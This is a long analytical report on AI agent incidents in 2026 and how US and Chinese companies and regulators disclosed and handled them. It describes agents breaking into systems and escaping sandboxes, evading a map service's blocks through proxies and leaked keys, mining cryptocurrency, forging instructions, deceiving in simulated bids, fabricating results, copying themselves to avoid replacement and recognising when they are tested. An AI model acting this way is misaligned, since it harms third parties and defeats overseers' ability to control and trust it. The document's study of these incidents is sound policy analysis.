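The fastest disclosure came from Hugging Face, a victim that detected the intrusion itself and published what it knew. DseWiki's moderators had also noticed the agents and were deleting pages in June, but OpenAI's part became widely known only through Reuters. In the other cases, the public depended on the developer's records or the press. The table includes only cases that became public. OpenAI found several of its incidents by searching billions of past runs, so a company that does not search will have fewer incidents to report and will look safer, as a secretive state does.

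### What the companies stopped

OpenAI took the models involved out of use within days. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's family, except for one copy that it found later, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. In its plan of action, it promised tighter isolation, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for incidents. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that OpenAI also temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

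OpenAI then paused more of its research. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to the stage of training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

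These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. At the end of the month OpenAI shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

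Giving up a release while racing other companies is expensive, and Boeing did nothing comparable between its two crashes. The company's own tests and embarrassment led to the halts, without an order from any government. But in the same weeks OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which its researchers warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Nolan reports that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A few days earlier, the company had named monitoring as a central part of its plan.

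It is also unclear whether developers yet know how to remove the cause. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected a side effect of training against another kind of attack but was "uncertain" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*). On 3 December it acknowledged that passing safety tests does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, partly because stronger models can recognise when they are being tested (RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026)). OpenAI's staff may be willing to fix the fault but not yet able to find it, whereas the RBMK's designers knew by 1983 what was wrong with their control rods and could have fixed it.

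### Washington and the states

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in when it happened, according to Nolan. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to report serious incidents or undergo audits, but the thresholds are high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not have covered these events.

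A law of this kind applies only after the disaster that early signs are meant to help prevent. American aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, must now disclose a system like MCAS even if it has never harmed anyone.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may therefore have told European officials about a case that it had declined to discuss with members of Congress. Reporting to a regulator does not inform the public, which learned of the case from Reuters.

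The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. At about the same time, days after announcing an incident channel with China, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace earlier in September and Altman had agreed.

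Companies have reasons to ask for rules that suit them. Altman complained that when AI companies urge precautions, people accuse them of trying to capture the regulator, and that when they urge speed, people beg them not to kill everyone. Both suspicions can be reasonable. But the United States has no federal body that licenses AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so there was no such regulator for companies to capture or to order a model out of service.

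Investigators and prosecutors have been more active. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden what happened from the public. Altman called the Hugging Face incident "a complete mistake" but rejected Bonta's description. Two days after the suit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She did not name the banks.

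These cases may take years, as Boeing's did, and Boeing's ended without a conviction. Before then, they may be useful for the evidence they uncover. If Bonta's suit survives OpenAI's early objections, his office can demand internal records and question executives under oath. METR's team could not do that, and neither could Ryan and Casar when they wrote their letter.

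## AI agents from Chinese companies and China's reporting rules

China's public record of AI agents exceeding their limits is much thinner than America's. Tencent appears to have been the first major Chinese company to acknowledge such an incident on the open internet. It did so on 16 October 2026, two days after independent researchers published a full report on it. Other Chinese developers have used technical papers to describe problems with their agents, most of which arose during training and testing. China's rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

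### Tencent's agents and Alibaba's maps

Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, also develops AI models under the name Hunyuan. From 28 September to 8 October, agents on its cloud servers in Hong Kong tried repeatedly to get data from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Each agent had the mundane task of finding what share of Amap's users arrived at each entrance of one park, museum, zoo or hospital. One agent found that 71 per cent of visitors to Chengdu Zoo used the north gate, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026).

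Amap blocks automated requests, so the agents tried other routes, such as sending requests through other organisations' websites and using access keys that programmers had left exposed in public code. The researchers recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). They found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main defences or entered private systems, so the episode was much milder than the break-in at Hugging Face.

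The researchers, a loose group of volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers, had previously looked for traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described in September. Tencent's agents had passed many of their requests through a public scanning service that keeps an open log, where the group spotted the pattern. Other investigators had used the same log to find agents linked to OpenAI. The method doesn't need a company's cooperation, so it works equally well on American and Chinese agents that leave traces in public.

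| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | The agents' first recorded attempts | 0 |
| 4 October | Swarmchasers publishes a preliminary report on the busiest day of the activity | 6 |
| 8 October | Last recorded attempts | 10 |
| 14 October | Swarmchasers publishes its full report | 16 |
| 16 October | Tencent acknowledges the activity | 18 |

The public learned of the activity within six days, sooner than in most of the American cases, but only because outsiders happened to be looking. Tencent has not said when its own staff noticed, so its exact disclosure lag is unknown. If they learned from the preliminary report, the lag was 12 days. The agents continued for four days after that report, apart from a pause of about eight hours, and Tencent had not explained why by the time TechRadar published *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*.

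The preliminary report linked the agents to Tencent only tentatively. One clue was their use of Tencent's cloud, but *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that anyone can rent space there. Another was a server name, which its operator could have chosen freely. The researchers then noticed an agent using their own term, "fleet", which suggested that the agents were reading the report. They added a message to the report that human readers couldn't see, and several agents replied.

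Some of the agents identified themselves as Anthropic's model Claude, but the researchers thought this unlikely because of how the agents wrote. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, a more plausible explanation is that Tencent had given them instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. An agent's description of itself is therefore poor evidence of who is responsible for it.

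Tencent's Hunyuan unit confirmed on X that it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models, and said that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". It said that its own models were not the source and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and it promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. Outsiders can't check what it said about the models, although people close to Tencent had reportedly told the researchers the same thing.

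Calling the episode "unintended" leaves out Tencent's part in it. TechRadar noted that if a test asks for data that only Amap displays, and Amap blocks such agents, an agent can hardly find the right answer without evading the block. OpenAI had also listed impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in.

Alibaba declined to comment. Its defences automatically stopped most of the requests, but it has not said whether any of its staff noticed them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had announced the intrusion into its own systems. Alibaba may have thought the matter too small to discuss. It also builds agents, and may not have wanted to encourage companies to expose one another. No evidence has emerged that the government told it to keep quiet.

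### What the developers have published

Alibaba had already had trouble with ROME, an agent that a team linked to the company was training on Alibaba's cloud. Early one morning the cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the alert times with the training records and found that the flagged traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

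The agent had diverted some of the training computers to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have allowed remote access to the server. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them. The developers reported this themselves in *Let It Flow* (2025), including their wrong first guess, and concluded that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They then built training data and tests to make the agent safer. The press began covering the story in March 2026. The developers' account does not date the incident, so it is not possible to tell how long they took to disclose it.

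In the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), compared technical papers from several Chinese laboratories. The laboratories all described reward hacking, which OpenAI had blamed for the Hugging Face break-in. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek each reported that agents had used the network access available from their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run them, to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

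DeepSeek has disclosed the most. Its agents tried to forge official instructions, brought down internal systems and found another way to reach GitHub after the company had denied them access. Some exploited newly published software flaws or deleted important system files in their test environments, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. The company tightened its access controls. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its researchers also restrict internet access during coding tests and remove the stored history of the code, where an agent might find the solution.

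Moonshot was less forthcoming. It wrote that its model Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively", but it did not mention any tendency to leave the sandbox for answers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute. Colville attributes an August test to Frontier Security, an American start-up, and describes a misconfigured sandbox that let the model reach selected websites, including GitHub. These seem likely to be the same test, in which case the model used access that the testers had left open.

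In June, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" and follows inevitably from training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. In September, another Alibaba group compared the company's latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, though Alibaba's model also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, and the researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

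None of the laboratories reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation. Technical papers are a poor source of evidence about such incidents because companies write them mainly to present a model, choose which failures to include and need not publish until the model is ready.

### The Reuters review

Reuters journalists examined more than 200 documents, from university research to company reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. They found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, but no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown. The earlier case doesn't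 clearly contradict this, since Tencent's agents reached public websites without breaking into private systems.

Most of the cases came from controlled experiments that researchers had often designed to provoke failure:

- **A simulated tender (March 2026).** Researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for customer contracts, after telling each agent what its product could do. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 in 88 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 84 per cent. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents could learn from earlier rounds.
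- **Broken tools (December 2025).** Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with missing files or faulty tools. Instead of admitting failure, agents guessed at answers, substituted sources, simulated results or fabricated files. The researchers distinguished this from ordinary AI errors because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.
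- **Self-copying (March 2025).** At Fudan University in Shanghai, a system using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself to another computing environment after it came across information that it was about to be replaced. Nobody had told it to do so.

American models behaved similarly in the tender experiment and also fabricated results in the broken-tools study, so the problem doesn't seem specific to Chinese models. The tender experiment is relevant in practice because government guidance in May listed bidding as a possible use for agents. But a high rate of false claims in a game doesn't show how often an agent would deceive a real customer.

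Chinese scientists did much of this work and published it openly, which the Soviet specialists who found the fault in Chernobyl's control rods could not have done. China evidently allows open research on how AI models misbehave in general, which is less sensitive than a report that a named company's agents have entered someone's systems.

### Reporting to the state

China's 2025 National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Colville notes that they do not require anyone to tell the public. The online disease reporting system that China built after SARS similarly sent information to Beijing without giving the public a right to it.

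China's reporting rules are stricter on paper than American federal law, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator that receives such reports can warn other companies and order repairs without publicity. But the rules apply only to serious incidents, so a company might decide that a case like Tencent's did not qualify. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has reported an incident or what the authorities did about it.

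The state also controls how companies publish software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. Z.ai's website had a public ledger of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but the company later took it down and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Governments have a good reason to delay news of a flaw until it is repaired, but that reason hardly applies here because Z.ai had claimed to list only flaws that were already public.

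In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Agents in sensitive fields or key industries could face extra testing and product recalls. If the government enforces recalls, it will have a way to correct AI models that no American federal agency has.

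The CAC has also overseen three versions of an AI safety framework. The first, in September 2024, listed the risk that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). It lists risks closer to what laboratories had already seen, including agents that obtain permissions on their own, deceive evaluators, conceal their abilities or exploit weaknesses in isolated environments. OpenAI had publicly described several of these behaviours in August, so the drafters may have benefited from American disclosures.

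China's standards allow AI developers to commission outside assessments, but China has not proposed stationing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. Outsiders can also examine many Chinese models without permission, because the developers release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, independently assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier models, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Tests of a released model can't show what happened during its training.

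A newer proposal could discourage disclosure further. On 16 October, the day of Tencent's statement, two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft would ban the export of systems with a high success rate at escaping sandboxes or copying themselves, unless they are already public. The commerce ministry said the controls would help to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But a developer who published evidence that an unreleased model could escape would give the ministry grounds to ban its export. Chinese companies are looking for customers abroad, so they would have a strong reason not to publish such evidence.

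### Official concern and the argument over slowing down

Chinese officials have taken the American incidents seriously. On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, said that models escaping from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks" and called for a "high degree of vigilance". She did not name the companies or their country. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

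The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, gave a more specific warning on 17 September in a WeChat article about the OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). A Chinese ministry can safely discuss a foreign company's failure, and a detailed public warning about it is still useful to Chinese developers. Chinese officials have not yet publicly addressed those developers' own failures in a comparable way.

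The strongest warning from a Chinese expert appeared on 30 September in *Study Times*, a newspaper published for Communist Party officials by the party's training school. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, argued that nobody should develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, until it is guaranteed to be controllable. He cited the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic had with their agents. If countries put competition ahead of governance and "cover up problems with information silos", he wrote, AI's "Chernobyl moment" would be only a matter of time. The party newspaper let him criticise secrecy in general terms, and he did not accuse any Chinese body of it.

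Zeng's condition conflicts with what parts of the industry are aiming for. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the company's goal is superintelligence, and AI that improves itself. Chinese researchers and state media have also answered American calls for a slowdown by saying that it could preserve American companies' lead. They have a point, because if every laboratory stopped at once, the leader would stay ahead. But the objection applies to a general freeze, not to safeguards that each country adopts for its own laboratories or to telling other developers about a dangerous incident. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, proposes direct channels through which companies and researchers in both countries could share safety information, though she also wants both countries to slow down.

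### Fewer incidents or fewer disclosures

Chinese companies may have had fewer serious incidents because their models are weaker. CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such cases. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese examples showed the same warning signs "in less capable systems" and were not particularly dangerous yet.

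Chinese companies may also have disclosed fewer of their incidents. In the United States, the public learned of several cases from a victim, from employees who spoke to Reuters, or from companies under pressure to search their past tests. These routes are all weaker in China. Alibaba said nothing about the attempts on its maps. Chinese companies have not faced similar public scrutiny or whistleblowing employees, and Colville reports that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policies. Colville also notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said of incidents in China like the one at Hugging Face, "We don't know if there have been any."

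The victim's location helps separate the two explanations. A foreign company could disclose an intrusion by a Chinese agent without asking Beijing, just as Sweden could report radiation from Chernobyl without asking Moscow. No company has done so, and the Reuters review found no such case. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese agents have seldom, if ever, done serious damage abroad, though a victim may not notice an intrusion or know whose agent caused it. The lack of reports from Chinese victims is much weaker evidence, because if one company's agents had broken into another's systems inside China, both companies could have told the authorities, as the rules require, without anyone else hearing of it.

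Weaker models could explain the lack of reported incidents from Chinese companies only for a limited time. If Chinese models were three to six months behind when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they should reach a similar level by about January 2027, and laboratories that run similar tests should begin to see similar incidents. If Chinese companies still report none well after that, weaker models will be a less convincing explanation.

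## Whether the historical record carries over to AI misalignment

Reactors, viruses and airliners differ from AI agents in ways that could make their history a poor guide to AI misalignment. Some writers expect China's habit of concealment to make an AI catastrophe more likely there. Others think it hardly matters which country builds the AI, or that competition matters more than the form of government.

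### The case against China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2023 that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, taken from their *Foreign Affairs* essay, begins with Chernobyl. Early on, when people worried about the arms race, few would have expected the Cold War's worst nuclear disaster to happen at an obscure power station. Drexel and Kelley blame the disaster on the failure of simple safety measures and an authoritarian government's mishandling of the crisis.

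They explained their reasons in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. About four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with some 35 per cent of Americans. Kelley thought the danger lay in the causes of this optimism, not the optimism itself. These included a loose safety culture and "state-induced disaster amnesia", in which the authorities keep past accidents out of public memory. She said Americans had once been as hopeful about technology, but hard lessons had made them warier. She also said China had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about COVID-19, SARS and, in the 1990s, HIV-contaminated blood, so potential whistleblowers could expect to be treated harshly and achieve little.

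Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the argument in a later CNAS report. They cited earlier attempts to rush an industry's development, such as the Great Leap Forward, which caused the famine of 1958–61. They also argued that countries slightly behind in a technological race take the greatest risks to catch up.

The evidence on whistleblowers is strong, and Li Wenliang's reprimand, the CAAC's silence about flight 5735 and the studies of missing pandemic deaths are all consistent with it. The choice of disasters is a weaker point, because a list of American failures that included Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX would look alarming too, and neither list shows how many dangerous projects went well. Chinese airlines, for example, became very safe under the same party and censors.

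Drexel's gene-editing example is also less clear than he suggests. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. An American magazine broke the story, and He Jiankui published videos about it himself. Several American scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet. China's regulators failed to detect the experiment, but once it was public the authorities stopped his work within days, and a court later jailed him for three years.

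Drexel also said that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. That was a fair reading in 2023, but China's internet regulator now officially lists agents that deceive their evaluators as a risk, and a party newspaper has published Zeng Yi's warning about an AI "Chernobyl moment". It is still unclear whether such warnings change what laboratories do.

The argument also runs together two probabilities. A developer must first build a system capable of escaping control, and people must then miss or ignore the signs. If *b* is the chance that a country's developers build such a system and *m* the chance that people there fail to catch the fault, the risk from China relative to the risk from the United States is roughly

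(*b* in China ÷ *b* in the US) × (*m* in China ÷ *m* in the US).

Almost all of Drexel and Kelley's evidence concerns *m*. If Chinese institutions were twice as likely to miss the signs, but American companies, being ahead, were three times as likely to build the system in the next few years, China would be two thirds as likely as the United States to be the source. These numbers are invented, and the answer would reverse if Chinese developers caught up. But the example shows why a record of concealment cannot settle the question alone.

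### When the outcome is the same everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take a very different view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can use present methods to give a superintelligent AI the aims its makers intend, so it would be equally deadly whoever built it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed a milder version of this worry in an essay published on 22 November 2026. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times more capable than people.

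If the premise is right, the regime makes no difference to the harm an escaped system does, but it can still affect the probability of an escape. Suppose a dangerous system gives three warnings before it escapes, and each warning has a 50 per cent chance of reaching someone who stops the work in one country and a 30 per cent chance in another. The first country would miss all three 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the second about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so an escape is nearly three times as likely in the second. In practice, the gap would probably be smaller, because an organisation that ignores one warning is likely to ignore the next.

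Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there may be little to learn from the early warnings. Developers can correct a weak system that misbehaves, but they get no second attempt with the first system strong enough to defeat them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and a repair that worked on them might fail on a stronger successor. In that case, the useful question is which government would stop its developers before they built such a system. History offers little help in answering it, since none of the governments studied here gave up a technology it badly wanted because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

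The irrelevance claim also applies only to AI that escapes human control. If people keep control, it matters a great deal who they are. Part of the American case for staying ahead rests on that possibility, so the two sides are often talking about different futures.

### Racing and halting

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition could make any developer careless in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams.

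In a race between two teams that both know the leader's advantage, *d*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d* ÷ *e*, so the leader can't choose a higher level than that without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

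Regime type does not appear in the formula, which is the strongest reason to think that racing matters more. It may still affect *e*, because Americans and Chinese who fear each other's political systems would lose more by coming second. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Washington saw the contest as "a winner-takes-all race". A larger lead also makes the leader safer in the model, which is an argument for American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But most of OpenAI's immediate rivals, such as Anthropic and Google, are American, and chip controls do not widen its lead over them.

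The model leaves out reasons for caution unrelated to winning. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed faults in its own tests, but reporters and members of Congress were also pressing it. Democracy contributes to this kind of outside scrutiny, so the effects of competition and regime type are hard to separate in this case.

A one-party state could in principle stop the AI race at home much faster than a democracy. In July 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and a large private industry collapsed within months. An American president who tried to do the same to AI companies would need Congress to act or face a long fight in court.

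China's leaders may also have less to give up by accepting a halt. Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they were less convinced than Americans of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted this and thought China was simply behind. If Remler is right, its leaders would find a halt much harder to accept. Outsiders would also struggle to verify a halt, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

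### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The people who ran reactors and aircraft sometimes hid faults, but an inspector who got past them could trust the instruments. AI agents, however, have already tampered with their own records, and stronger models can recognise when they are being tested. A company in an open society may therefore report in good faith that its model is safe and be wrong. This weakens the main advantage of democracies, because a free press and independent courts are better at exposing what people hide than at finding what nobody knows.

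Knowledge of the most advanced models is also concentrated in a handful of private companies, much as nearly all of Britain's reactor experts worked for the Authority in 1957. Academics can study released models, but the dangerous behaviour of 2026 mostly occurred during training and testing.

Other countries could detect radioactive iodine from Chernobyl without Moscow's cooperation, but a model that conceals its abilities inside a data centre leaves nothing for a foreign government to measure. Outsiders can track agents that reach the open internet, as they did with Tencent's, but only once the agents are already out. Drexel wanted foreign governments to monitor Chinese laboratories as they do nuclear and space activity, but it is hard to see what a satellite could observe beyond the size of a building and its power supply.

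AI also gives people less time to act on a warning.

| Warning | Accident that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel channel failure at Leningrad, November 1975 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | More than 10 years |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 18 months |
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | Just over 4 months |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, May 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | About 6 weeks |

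Four cases with well-documented warnings can't establish a trend. Still, the Kemeny Commission took almost seven months to report, and a company may train and release a new model in that time. A newspaper investigation or a Chinese ministry's secret report could arrive too late.

Some AI models are also harder to correct than reactors were. The Soviet government could refit every RBMK reactor because it owned them all. Chinese companies release the weights of many models, and no government can recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

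The American government's own secrecy may be the largest threat to the American advantage. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that Trump has put a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its announced task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead, and private companies still build the models. If a later government moved the most advanced training into classified facilities, employees who talked could face prosecution, state officials would lose access to the records, and groups like METR would need security clearances. The situation would then resemble Rocky Flats, whose neighbours waited more than 12 years for information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has raised a similar possibility about China, asking whether its stated focus on practical applications might cover a hidden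 AGI programme.

### One hidden test result, in California and in Beijing

Suppose a developer's staff discover that their newest model failed several safety tests and altered the records to show that it had passed. Customers already use the model, and it has harmed nobody.

In California, the company would have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services only if the deception met the law's high threshold and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The company would make that judgement first, and it could plausibly decide that altered test scores did not meet the threshold. If it filed a report, the state's public records law would not entitle a journalist to see it. An outside auditor might also discover the deception. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January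 2027, according to iDNES.cz.

An employee responsible for such risks could report them to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the law would forbid the company to punish the employee for reporting if they reasonably believed that the public was in serious danger. Employees who tell a newspaper do not get the same protection. Some might still do so, as some apparently did over the German wiki, and the newspaper could publish what they said.

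The company's chief executive could withdraw the model that afternoon. Nobody outside the company has a comparable power. The attorney general could sue, but a judge would want evidence and would hear the company's objections. The president might try to use emergency powers, which the company could also challenge.

In Beijing, the rules on cybersecurity incidents would give the company four hours to report a serious case to the provincial internet regulator. But these rules were written for events that damage networks, data or society, so altered test scores that hurt nobody would probably fall outside them. The company might still tell officials informally, because it depends on their goodwill.

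An employee could report a threat to network security to the regulator or the police, and China's Cybersecurity Law promises to keep the informant's identity confidential. Going to the press would be much more dangerous. Censors could remove a Chinese article, and someone who spoke to a foreign reporter would take a risk like the one Jiang Yanyong took in 2003.

The internet regulator could order the model offline at once, and the company would hardly contest it. Party leaders could also make every other Chinese developer check for the same fault within days, which no American official could do. But this would happen only if someone willing to act learned of the fault. An official who had promoted the company as a national success could keep it quiet, and the employee would have no one else to report it to.

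The deciding step in both places is therefore whether the company judges that the discovery matters. California offers more ways to get around a company's silence, but Beijing can probably correct a fault faster if the company reports it promptly. Neither place's law would require anyone to warn developers in the other country.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China began discussing a way to warn each other in November 2023, when Xi and Biden met at Woodside, near San Francisco. Four people who attended the first formal talks, in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but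 the administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the meeting, which China's commerce ministry described as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks.

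Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington later that week and set the next dialogue for November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was still unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. On 28 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

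Chinese commentators also saw the gap. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, said the November AI dialogue between China and the US needed to define a major risk and settle which losses of control to report, how quickly, and what would follow if a country failed to report. It argued that without such reports, nobody could build up a record of cases or learn how the danger develops. ESReDA's guidelines make much the same point about industrial accidents.

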